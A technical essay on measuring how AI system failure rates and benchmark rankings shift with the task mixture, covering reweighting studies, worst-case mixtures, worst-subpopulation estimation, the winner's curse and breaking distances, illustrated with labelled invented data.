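Researchers have used reweighting to find out how much benchmark results depend on the choice of tasks. In an early example, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues at Microsoft recomputed the scores of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four benchmarks, using 100,000 random sets of weights on the individual prompts. Accuracy moved by up to 10% on three benchmarks, while scores on CNN/Daily Mail, a summarisation benchmark, moved by up to 3%. The top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings on ANLI, a test of logical inference, but the order of the models almost never changed on CNN/Daily Mail.

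These figures are weaker evidence about shifts in use than they seem, because random weights on separate prompts mostly cancel out, leaving something close to ordinary sampling error. For a model with 60% accuracy on ANLI's 1,200 test prompts, random weighting would give a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 100,000 results would then be about 12 points apart, roughly the spread that Ailem and colleagues found. The swaps on ANLI therefore mainly show that the top two models were nearly tied. When users change what they ask for, all the prompts in a category gain or lose weight together, so the effects do not cancel in the same way.

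Ailem and colleagues also grouped prompts on which the models tended to succeed or fail together. When they kept one prompt from each group or changed the weights within groups, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. These changes are closer to a change in the task mix, although the groups came from the models' results, not from what users want.

Changing the weights can change a score only if performance differs across tasks. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured this unevenness within 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models. They sorted each benchmark's questions into groups on which a model made similar predictions, then calculated how evenly its accuracy was spread across those groups. Removing questions from overrepresented groups substantially changed the scores on uneven benchmarks, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA, but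 had little effect on even ones, such as BoolQ. Part of this contrast arose because they removed more questions from the more uneven benchmarks, but its direction is what the formula for $R(w)$ predicts.

More recently, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on five benchmarks using only the half of the questions that least favoured any one model family, such as Llama or Qwen. They weighted those questions to keep the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between models from different families reversed. But among pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% reversed on four of the benchmarks.

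Part of that is the effect of using fewer questions. On those four benchmarks, random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty reversed 11% to 25% of the near-tied pairs, so the choice of questions added 17 to 29 percentage points. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, it added nothing. Because the subject mix stayed fixed, reweighting by subject would not have predicted these reversals. A system that scores half a point better than the one it replaces may therefore not be better on next quarter's tasks, even if the category shares stay the same.

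Larger gaps can also depend on the weights. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods for finding the right stored instructions for an agent. One method leads when a certain type of query has no weight, and another leads when that type has at least half the weight, although neither method's answers have changed. By contrast, the top three models in the agent benchmark *NFTBench* (2026) are the same under three different weightings, and the largest change in rank is from fourth to sixth.

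### When only some outcomes are on record

Every task in a held-out library has a grade, but a developer who uses results from real traffic may have grades for only some tasks. Users report some failures and ignore others, and reviewers may choose the cases that are easiest to check. The recorded failure rate can then be wrong even for the current mixture.

For example, suppose half of the coding tasks are short, with a failure rate of 4%, and half are long, with a failure rate of 16%, so the true overall rate is 10%. If reviewers grade 80% of the short tasks but only 20% of the long ones, the recorded rate is 6.4%. Now suppose long tasks grow to 70% of coding, which raises the true rate to 12.4%. Correcting only for the shift gives 8.4%, and correcting only for the missing grades gives 10%. To get 12.4%, the developer has to multiply two weights for each graded task, one for how much more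 or less common its kind has become and one for how rarely reviewers grade that kind.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine the two corrections in a single estimator. It uses old cases, only some of which have a recorded outcome, and new cases that have none. The developer first trains a model $\hat\mu$ on the graded old cases to predict the loss (here, whether the system fails) from features such as length. The average prediction over the $n_T$ new cases is a first estimate. The estimator then corrects it with the prediction errors on the graded old cases:

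$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n_T}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{new}} \hat\mu(x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \in \text{graded old}} \hat a(x_i)\,\big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the recorded loss and $\hat a(x_i)$ is the estimated ratio of new cases to graded old cases with features $x_i$. This weight corrects for both the shift and the missing grades. The developer fits $\hat\mu$ and $\hat a$ on data that excludes the cases in the formula. The remaining bias then depends on products of the errors in these fitted models, so it shrinks faster than the errors do.

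Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on US intensive-care records. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. They first simulated outcomes for the real patients so that the true error would be known, giving older patients a higher risk and a lower chance of a recorded result. The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the difference in patients overestimated the error at all three, and did so more as recording depended more on age. The results were less clear for total error, which also includes random variation. At two of the hospitals, one of the simpler corrections did about as well, and at the third the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

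They then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For a heart-failure marker at two hospitals and for low blood oxygen at one, correcting only for missing results gave a much lower estimate of the error than the combined estimator did. Nobody knows which estimate was right, because the untested patients have no results to check against.

The method assumes that the recorded features explain which outcomes are missing, and that cases with the same features have the same outcomes in both settings. Every estimator became biased in simulations that broke either assumption. This seriously limits the method for AI products, because whether a user reports a failure may depend on how badly it affected them, which the developer often can't see. Grading a random sample of traffic avoids this problem and is usually better when the developer can afford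 it.

### When to report a range

The developer can report a single number if it has good evidence for a particular mixture, or if the plausible mixtures all give nearly the same result. For example, moving ten points from writing to information raises the task failure rate by only 0.2 percentage points, well within the standard error. Otherwise, the developer should report a range and list the mixtures used to compute it.

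| Mixture (invented data) | Task failure rate | Safety failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 7.25% | 0.132% |
| Three points from writing to agentic tool use | 7.88% | 0.161% |
| Ten points from coding to health advice | 7.05% | 0.177% |
| Ten points from writing to agentic tool use | 9.35% | 0.230% |

The range for task failures, 7.05% to 9.35%, covers uncertainty about the mixture but not sampling error. With equal quotas, adding the 95% margin of error at each end widens it to about 5.9% to 10.6%. Reporting both ranges helps because more library tasks would narrow the second but not the first. A range matters most when a pass limit falls inside it, since the system then passes for some plausible mixtures and fails for others.

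Researchers have proposed similar reports for benchmarks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests publishing scores reweighted for a few standard deployment settings. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives a weighted score for one illustrative mixture, then shows how the score changes when the weights are equal or favour particular tasks. It also advises against treating small gaps in score as decisive without a statistical test on the same questions.

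When a developer is choosing between systems, a range of ranks may be more useful than a range of scores. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) calculates rank ranges within one benchmark, and *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) combines results from several tasks to estimate where a model would rank on a new task of the same general kind. If two systems' ranges overlap, the developer can compare them directly on the mixtures that matter most for the product.

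A range based on a list of mixtures can still be too narrow, because the list may leave out the worst-case choice of weights.

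## Finding the worst mixture within a set distance

Suppose the developer in the running example tests the three shifts that seem most likely. In the first, ten points of traffic move from writing to information. In the second, ten points move from coding to health advice. In the third, the calendar tool adds three points to agentic tool use. The highest safety failure rate across the three is 0.177%, so the system would stay under a limit of 0.20% in every test. But if ten points moved from writing to agentic tool use, the rate would be 0.230%, and the system would fail.

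With five categories, the developer could try all 20 ways of moving traffic from one category to another. With the 24 categories used for ChatGPT there are 552, and most real shifts involve several categories at once. A developer who guesses which shifts to test is also likely to miss combinations of attributes. Suppose half of the health questions are not in English, half come late in long conversations, and the two attributes are unrelated. If the safety failure rate is 1.7% for questions with both attributes and 0.1% for the rest, the category averages 0.50%. A developer who checked language and length separately would find a rate of 0.9% for non-English questions and 0.9% for late ones, and would miss that questions with both attributes fail almost twice as often.

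The developer can use past traffic and planned changes to decide how far the mixture may move, then calculate the highest failure rate for any mixture within that distance. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes the field this idea comes from, in which researchers look for decisions that do best under the worst distribution in a set. A tester's problem is easier, because the system stays the same and the tester only has to find the worst distribution.

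### Three limits on the shift

The simplest limit is on total variation distance. The largest rise comes from moving traffic from the category with the lowest rate to the one with the highest. For a distance $d$,

$$R_{\max} = R(w_0) + d\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

provided the lowest category has at least $d$ of the traffic. If it has less, the tester takes the rest from the next lowest. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the same result, but their measure of distance is twice as large as the one used here.

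In the running example, writing has the lowest rates of both task and safety failures, and agentic tool use has the highest. The worst mixture within a distance of 0.10 therefore moves ten percentage points of the mix from writing to agentic tool use, which gives 9.35% task failures and 0.230% safety failures. In other systems, the two kinds of failure may have different worst mixtures, so the tester should search for each separately.

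A limit on Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a more gradual shift. Let $q_k$ be the new shares. For a chosen $\lambda > 0$, the tester maximises the failure rate minus a penalty for distance:

$$\sum_k q_k r_k - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{w_k}$$

At the maximum, moving a little traffic between any two categories brings no gain. This requires $r_k - \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(q_k/w_k)$ to be the same for every category, which gives

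$$q_k = \frac{w_k\,e^{\lambda r_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

*Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) gives this formula with $1/\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$. Like any reweighting, this one cannot add new kinds of task.

With safety failure rates in per cent and $\lambda = 1$, the formula multiplies the share of writing by 1.02, information and coding by 1.05 each, health advice by 1.65 and agentic tool use by 2.72. Dividing by the total, 1.183, makes the shares add up to 1 again. The new mixture has a safety failure rate of about 0.213% and a divergence of 0.044 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). To find the worst mixture within a given divergence limit, the tester raises $\lambda$ until the divergence reaches that limit.

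The third limit is on the largest ratio of new to old share. If no category may more than double, the tester doubles the categories with the highest failure rates, one after another, until the shares add up to 100%. The result equals the average over the worst half of the present traffic. For task failures, that half consists of all agentic, coding and health tasks and half of the information tasks:

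$$\frac{0.05(25\%) + 0.20(10\%) + 0.10(8\%) + 0.15(6\%)}{0.50} = 9.9\%$$

The same calculation for safety failures gives 0.235%. The table shows the worst mixture for safety under each limit, except for the last column, which comes from a separate search for the worst task failure rate.

| Limit (invented data) | Writing | Information | Coding | Health | Agentic | Safety failures | Worst task failures |
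|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present mixture | 35% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.132% | 7.25% |
| Total variation 0.10 | 25% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 0.230% | 9.35% |
| Divergence 0.044 | 30% | 27% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 0.213% | 8.8% |
| No share more than doubles | 0% | 42% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 0.235% | 9.9% |

The three failure rates are close, but the mixtures are very different. Agentic tool use can triple under the limit on total variation, while writing disappears under the limit on the ratio, which moves 35 points of traffic. Applying both limits gives a more plausible result. If at most ten points may move and no category may more than double, the worst mixture for safety adds five points each to agentic tool use and health advice, and its safety failure rate is 0.205%. The worst task failure rate under the same limits is 8.60%.

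The limits also differ in how much they depend on single estimates. Gotoh and colleagues show that, for small shifts, the worst-case rise under total variation depends only on the gap between the highest and lowest rates, while under Kullback-Leibler divergence it depends on the standard deviation of all the rates. One badly measured category can therefore completely change the total variation result. For a small Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, the rise is about $\sqrt{2D}$ times the standard deviation. In the example, this predicts a safety failure rate of 0.204%, slightly below the exact 0.213%.

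### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A search over five categories cannot find a combination of language and length within one category on which the system performs badly. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a search over many attributes at once, including continuous ones such as length. The tester chooses the attributes $Z$ and a minimum share $\alpha$. The search covers subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data and whose membership depends only on $Z$. The examples in a subpopulation need not share a label or have anything obvious in common.

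Let $\mu(Z)$ be the failure rate of cases with attributes $Z$. The highest average failure rate among these subpopulations is

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the cutoff above which the worst share $\alpha$ of cases lies, and $W_\alpha$ is the average of $\mu(Z)$ over those cases. Investors call this average conditional value at risk and use it to measure large losses. With the five categories as $Z$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the cutoff for task failures is 6% and the formula gives the 9.9% calculated above. The two calculations agree because no kind of task can exceed twice its present share in a group that makes up at least half of the traffic.

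The difficulty is that a tester sees whether each task failed, not the failure rate $\mu(Z)$ behind it. Sorting the tasks by their outcomes would put every failure into the worst half, and the estimate for the running example would be 7.25% / 0.5 = 14.5%. That group would exist only because the tester had already seen who failed. Li and colleagues therefore estimate $\mu$ first and the tail average second:

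1. Split the results into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a model $\hat\mu$ to predict failure from the attributes, and find the cutoff for the worst share $\alpha$ of predictions.
3. On the part set aside, calculate the tail average of the predictions.
4. Add a correction for the model's errors, using the actual outcomes of the cases above the cutoff.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

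For the $n$ cases in the part set aside, with outcomes $\ell_i$, the correction is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\tau(Z_i)\,\big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(Z_i)\big)$$

where $\hat\tau$ is $1/\alpha$ above the cutoff and 0 below it. If the model predicts a 9.0% failure rate for the worst half and those tasks actually fail 9.9% of the time, the correction adds 0.9 points. It removes the largest part of the first-stage error, so the confidence interval can be valid even when the prediction model learns slowly. It cannot make up for a model that ranks tasks badly. If $\hat\mu$ rates a dangerous group as safe, the group falls below the cutoff and the estimate is too low.

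The tester can also set a limit on acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which $W_\alpha$ stays within that limit. Li and colleagues call this size, $\alpha^*$, a certificate of robustness, and a smaller value is better. With a limit of 10% task failures, $\alpha^*$ in the running example would be about 0.49. Any group of tasks built from these categories that made up at least 49% of traffic would stay within the limit, but some smaller groups would not.

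Li and colleagues tested whether the method could choose a model for future data. The models sorted satellite images into 62 types of land use. Three were standard image models, and the fourth was based on CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. All four were about 60% accurate on 11,483 images from 2013 or earlier. Loss is a penalty that is largest for confident wrong answers. The researchers estimated each model's worst-case loss on these old images, using place, time, cloud cover and land use as attributes, and then compared the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

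| Model | Loss, old images | Loss, later images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, standard training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 31% |

A developer who chose by average loss on the old images would have picked the DenseNet with invariant training, which had the lowest accuracy on the later ones. The worst-case estimates favoured the CLIP-based model, by a margin that grew as $\alpha$ shrank, and that model did best on the later images by every measure in the table. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test had only one clear winner, and the researchers included CLIP because earlier work had already found it robust. The method also ranked the models without forecasting how far each would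 fall, and even the CLIP-based model was right on only 38% of the African images.

In a second test, which used predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients, the loss for the worst 5% was up to six times the average. Differences between patients were hard to see when the researchers looked at age and race separately, but clear when they combined the two. Small subpopulations require much more data, because only a share $\alpha$ of the cases falls in the tail.

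### Letting only part of the data change

A worst subpopulation can combine changes that would never occur together. For example, if a company adds a tool to its assistant, tool use may rise while users' ages and languages stay the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle this by dividing the variables into those whose distribution must stay the same and those that may shift. The worst subpopulation must then contain the same share $\alpha$ of the cases at every value of the fixed variables.

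In the running example, the developer could fix the five category shares and let only the share of drug-dose questions within health advice change. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that share can at most double, from 10% to 20%. At the failure rates given earlier, doubling it raises the safety failure rate for health advice to 0.90% and the overall rate to 0.172%.

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They held patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let doctors' ordering of a laboratory test change. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data, but for 23% of patients in the worst 39% of the sample. The rate at a second hospital was also 23%. The model's accuracy there was close to the estimate for the worst 39% and well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.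 This is a useful check on real data, but it involved only one new hospital in the same network, and the researchers used that hospital's known ordering rate to choose which estimate to compare.

Li and colleagues dispute that this method corrects its errors properly. Both groups correct for errors in the predicted failure rates, but Subbaswamy and colleagues also estimate the cutoff $\eta$ separately. Li and colleagues argue that this requires another correction, and that the proof of the method's accuracy is wrong. Whether or not the proof is sound, the formula itself seems to need no further correction. When the cutoff moves slightly, the estimate changes at the rate

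$$1 - \frac{P(\mu > \eta)}{\alpha}$$

Exactly a share $\alpha$ of cases lies above the true cutoff, so this rate is zero there and a small error in $\eta$ has almost no effect. This assumes that failure rates vary smoothly around the cutoff. With a few discrete groups, a whole group can lie exactly on the cutoff, in which case Subbaswamy and colleagues add a little random noise to the predictions to break the tie. They also warn that a prediction model may smooth over small groups with high losses, which makes the worst case look too mild when $\alpha$ is small.

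Even with some variables fixed, the worst subpopulation can be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a simulated clinic where half of the patients are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, so the order itself is a clue to the diagnosis. A search for the worst 20% within each group can pick only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, because each makes up 27% of its group. The資resulting subpopulation is what a hospital would see if it tested all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

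Thams and colleagues instead describe the shift with a few parameters and limit their size. In the simplest version, they add the same number $\delta$ to every patient's log-odds of being tested, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. With $\delta = 2$, the testing rate rises from 27% to 73% for healthy patients and from 73% to 95% for sick ones. With $\delta = -2$, it falls to 5% and 27%. Sick patients remain more likely to be tested in both cases. A small increase in testing slightly improved the model's performance, a large one made it worse, and a decrease hurt more than an increase. A second parameter can let the log-odds change by different amounts for sick and healthy patients.

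In the running example, adding 1 to the log-odds of agentic tool use would raise its share of traffic from 5% to 12.5%. If the other categories shrank in proportion, the safety failure rate would be 0.201%. A shift described this way is easy to discuss with the people who plan the product, but a poor choice of parameters can exclude the shift that actually happens.

The search becomes difficult when a shift has many parameters. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the present distribution with a quadratic function, whose maximum a computer can find quickly. They compared this method with maximising a reweighted estimate directly. The test used a classifier of artificial face images and shifts with 31 parameters. The quadratic method found the more harmful shift in 96 of 100 trials and took 0.01 seconds instead of about two. It is reliable only for small shifts, because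 the approximation gets worse as shifts get larger.

### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Critics call worst-case methods too conservative, which is a fair objection for ordinary traffic, since users are unlikely to move all ten points from a system's best category to its worst. But the worst case is an upper bound, so if the system stays within its pass limit even there, the developer doesn't need to know which way the traffic will move. Otherwise, the developer has to consider whether the mixture that exceeded the limit could really occur.

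Restricting what may change can make the worst mixture more realistic. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) argues that a worst case over individual sentences is too conservative because it can consist entirely of invalid sentences. Its method lets the proportions of topics change but keeps the distribution of sentences within each topic fixed. *SHARP* (2026) instead compares the social harms of language models mainly by their average risk score on the worst 5% of prompts. This score shows how severe the worst responses are, but it is not a forecast for a shifted mixture, because those prompts may not become more common together.

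Knowing the form of a shift helps most when the shift is large. In a worked example from *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024), only the inputs shift, and their relation to the outcome stays the same. A method that ignores this needs a set of distributions large enough to cover every kind of change, and its decisions become more cautious as the shift grows. The method that uses the known structure becomes less cautious.

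The developer can also bound each category by its own past movement. Suppose writing has never moved by more than 6 points in a quarter, information by more than 5, coding by more than 4, health advice by more than 3 and agentic tool use by more than 2. The calendar tool raises the upper bound for agentic tool use by another 3 points, to 10% of traffic. The total shift is still limited to 10 points.

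With the bounds, the worst safety mixture adds five points to agentic tool use and three to health advice, and takes six from writing and two from information or coding. The bounds lower the worst safety failure rate from 0.230% to 0.195% and the worst task failure rate from 9.35% to 8.50%. If the limit on safety failures were 0.20%, the system would pass only with the bounds. Since the bounds can decide the result, the developer has to set them before seeing the failure rates.

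*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets a separate limit for each feature in a similar way, using historical data or expert judgement. In its experiments, the resulting models still performed well when the limits were estimated imprecisely. This is somewhat reassuring, although the experiments involved training a classifier rather than testing a general assistant.

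A worst case can also be too optimistic, because the search covers only recorded attributes. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide shifts into observable and unobservable parts and note that the usual corrections address only the observable part. They calculate how bad performance could become for a given strength of the missing variables. For example, a developer who records topic and language but not whether a user is in distress could use such a bound to estimate how strong the influence of distress would have to be for the system to miss the pass limit. The developer would still have to judge whether an influence that strong is plausible.

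### Why the worst group in a sample looks worse than it is

A search for the mixture with the highest failure rate tends to give more weight to categories whose measured rates are too high by chance. Suppose a system has 24 equally common categories, each with a true task failure rate of 8%, so that shifting the mixture cannot change its overall rate. If the tester runs 300 tasks per category, the highest measured rate will be about 11% on average and the lowest about 5%. A search within a total variation distance of 0.10 would then predict a rise in the overall rate to about 8.6%, all of it due to chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse because it usually concerns the best candidate in a comparison.

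In the face-image experiment by Thams and colleagues, directly maximising the reweighted estimate had the same problem. The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. The search found shifts that seemed to lower it to 82.1% on average, but accuracy on new data from the shifted distributions was 88.9%, so the real drop was about a quarter of the predicted one. The quadratic method predicted 86.3% for the shifts it chose, and the true accuracy was 87.4%.

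Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the effect for language models. They had a 12-billion-parameter model classify online comments from the CivilComments dataset as toxic or not, and grouped the comments by which of eight identities, such as a religion or race, they mentioned. For a typical prompt, the identity with the lowest accuracy remained the lowest in only 47% of resamples of the same data. Taking the minimum made the worst group look 1.3 percentage points less accurate than it was. On two other benchmarks, the worst group stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and the error was about 0.1 points or less. The bias therefore matters most when several groups are nearly tied.

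Chance can also make it look as if a developer has fixed the worst group. Marchenko and Somov tried 36 alternative prompts on CivilComments, most of them written by automatic optimisers. The best one raised the worst group's accuracy by 1.9 points, but the best of 36 prompts would raise it by 2.7 points on average through chance alone.

The worst-group score can also understate an improvement. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy for Amharic, the weakest language, by 6.1 points. German then became the weakest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A developer should therefore report the change for the group that was originally worst as well as the change in the worst-group score.

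To remove the upward bias, the tester can use the first sample only to choose the worst mixture, then estimate that mixture's failure rate from a second sample. Because the second sample wasn't used to choose the mixture, its chance errors are as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. In the example with 24 equal categories, the second estimate would average 8.0%, and the apparent rise would disappear.

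But the second estimate can underestimate the true worst case, because the mixture chosen from the first sample may be the wrong one. Suppose the tester in the running example has 300 health tasks and 300 agentic tasks. The agentic tasks have twice the true safety failure rate, but there is about a one-in-six chance that the health tasks produce more safety failures, and the search would then move traffic into health advice. On average, the true worst case lies between the first sample's figure and the second's, so the tester should report both. If they are far apart, the library is too small to identify the worst mixture.

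Splitting an existing sample in two makes the estimates from each half less precise. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the bias is largest with small samples, noisy data and near-ties. When one candidate is clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate often has the smaller total error. Agentic tool use clearly has the highest rate of task failures, at 25% compared with 10% for the next category, so a tester could use all the data without splitting it. Safety failures are rare enough that a second sample is needed, which the developer could get by replaying another set of recent conversations.

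When new data are too expensive, the correction in Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a valid confidence interval for the selected candidate from a single sample. It adjusts automatically to the amount of selection bias and allows the candidates' results to depend on one another, as they do here because neighbouring mixtures use most of the same test results.

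Finer categories help to find hidden weak points, but they make the selection problem worse. Marchenko and Somov showed this by dividing the examples of MultiNLI, a test of logical inference, into random groups. When the whole test was one group, 17 of 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the original, but when the same predictions were split into ten random groups, none had a significant gain in worst-group accuracy. A tester can check a real set of categories in the same way, by shuffling the category labels among the tasks and repeating the search. If the shuffled categories produce a worst case about as bad as the real ones, the test gives no evidence that the system depends on the mixture.

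## Finding the smallest shift that breaks a requirement

A worst-case search starts from a shift size, but few developers can say whether traffic will move by 5 points or by 15. Most can say what failure rate they would not accept, since they can relate failures to complaints, refunds or people harmed. It is therefore often easier to set a limit on the failure rate and solve for the smallest shift that pushes the rate past it. The size of that shift is the breaking distance. The certificate $\alpha^*$ of Li and colleagues does the same for subpopulations.

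### Calculating the breaking distance

Under total variation, the worst failure rate rises in a straight line as the permitted distance grows. Setting that rate equal to the pass limit $L$ and solving for the distance gives

$$d^* = \frac{L - R(w_0)}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

This holds if the category with the lowest rate has at least $d^*$ of the traffic. If $L$ is higher than the rate in every category, no mixture of those categories can break the limit.

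Suppose the developer in the running example sets limits of 0.20% for safety failures and 10% for task failures. Then

$$d^*_{\text{safety}} = \frac{0.20 - 0.132}{1.00 - 0.02} = 0.069, \qquad d^*_{\text{task}} = \frac{10 - 7.25}{25 - 4} = 0.131$$

The safety limit breaks when about 7% of traffic moves from writing to agentic tool use, and the task limit breaks when about 13% does. Shifts in other directions would have to be much larger to break either limit.

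| Traffic moves (invented data) | Points to reach 0.20% safety failures | Points to reach 10% task failures |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to agentic tool use | 6.9 | 13.1 |
| Coding to agentic tool use | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| All other categories, in proportion, to agentic tool use | 7.4 | 14.7 |
| Writing to health advice | 14.2 | Never |
| Coding to health advice | 15.1 | Never |
| Writing to information | Never | Never |

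The breaking distance can also change which fault a developer fixes first. Suppose there is time to cut the safety failure rate by 0.4 percentage points in either health advice or agentic tool use. Health advice has twice the traffic, so on the current mixture the health fix lowers the overall failure rate further, to 0.092% compared with 0.112% for the agentic fix. But the agentic fix raises the breaking distance to 15.2 points, while the health fix raises it only to 11.0. A developer who expects the mixture to stay the same should fix health advice first, and one who expects agentic use to grow should probably start with agentic tool use.

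Small errors in the measured rates have a large effect on $d^*$. If the developer replays 10,000 agentic conversations and finds 100 safety failures, the 95% interval for the agentic rate is roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. With the other rates fixed, $d^*$ could be anywhere from 4.9 to 10.0 points. If there are three failures in 300 library tasks, the interval for the library rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, and at 2.9% the system would already be over the limit. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) recommends focusing on the lower end of the interval for the distance, because an overestimate would make the system look more robust than it is.

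### Comparing it with real movement

A developer who fixes the failure rate first still has to decide later whether a 7-point shift is large. That is easier to judge when they can compare a particular task mixture with a record of past shifts.

By that standard, the 7-point shift needed to break the safety limit is not large. The mixture on Claude's consumer site moved at least that far in three months. The 13-point shift needed to break the task limit is smaller than Claude's shift between weekdays and weekends or the change in ChatGPT's work share over a year. Going by size alone, the safety limit could break within three months and the task limit within a year.

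Judging these shifts by size alone is too pessimistic, because they went in other directions. On Claude's site, traffic moved from coursework to personal use, not from writing to agentic tasks. The running example's own history also gives less cause for concern, because the safety failure rate cannot exceed 0.195% within the bounds set earlier from each category's past movement, so no mixture within those bounds breaks the limit.

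A fair comparison also needs the same categories on both sides, and traffic records often have fewer labels than the library. Spini suggests a way round this for policy experiments. One of his questions is how different the recipients of public health insurance could be from those in an experiment in Oregon before its benefits disappeared. Census data for other states include age and education but not the experiment's measure of health. His measure of distance is Kullback-Leibler divergence, which splits exactly into a part for the recorded attributes and a part for the rest:

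$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{all}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{recorded}) + \text{average } \mathrm{KL}(\text{unrecorded, given recorded})$$

The recorded part is therefore a lower bound on the total divergence, and the analyst can try different assumptions about the unrecorded part. Suppose a tester has calculated a breaking divergence of 0.03 from topic and length together, but an older product's records give only topic, which moved by 0.02. The requirement would still have been met under that shift if changes in length added less than 0.01.

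### Stability as a Kullback-Leibler divergence

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system as the least Kullback-Leibler divergence at which its expected loss reaches a threshold. Let $P$ be the present distribution, $Q$ a shifted one, $\ell$ the loss and $y$ the threshold. Then

$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q \big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \ge y\big\} = \sup_{\lambda \ge 0} \big\{\lambda y - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda \ell}]\big\}$$

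The second expression is called the dual form. It replaces a search over every possible distribution with a search over one number, $\lambda$. To see why it works, take categories with present shares $w_k$, new shares $q_k$ and failure rates $r_k$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\ln \sum_k w_k e^{\lambda r_k} = \ln \sum_k q_k\,\frac{w_k}{q_k}\,e^{\lambda r_k} \;\ge\; \lambda R(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,w)$$

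For every $\lambda$, any mixture with a failure rate of at least $y$ is therefore at least $\lambda y - \ln \sum_k w_k e^{\lambda r_k}$ away. The two sides are equal when each new share is proportional to $w_k e^{\lambda r_k}$, which is also the mixture that a worst-case search under a divergence limit produces. The $\lambda$ that maximizes this bound gives the exact distance to the nearest such mixture.

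For the safety limit of 0.20%, with rates in per cent, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.875, and the stability is 0.175 − 0.143 = 0.032 nats. In the nearest breaking mixture, agentic tool use grows from 5% to 10.4% of traffic and health advice from 10% to 13.4%. This shift moves 8.8 points of traffic, more than the 6.9 points under total variation, but its divergence is smaller because it spreads the growth over two categories. Moving 6.9 points from writing to agentic tool use has a divergence of 0.042 nats. The stability for the 10% task limit is 0.122 nats, so under this measure too, a smaller shift breaks the safety limit than the task limit.

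As in the search for the worst subpopulation, the loss must be the expected failure rate for each kind of task, not the outcome of each task. With raw outcomes, the stability for the safety limit would be 0.00015 for every system with an overall failure rate of 0.132%, even one that failed equally often in every category.

### How much data a large degradation requires

Namkoong and colleagues also work out how accurately anyone can estimate stability from $n$ observations. They consider losses, such as waiting times, that have no upper limit but whose very large values become rarer at a roughly exponential rate. For thresholds not far above the present average, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. Beyond a certain threshold, the error shrinks more slowly, and they prove that no estimator can do substantially better.

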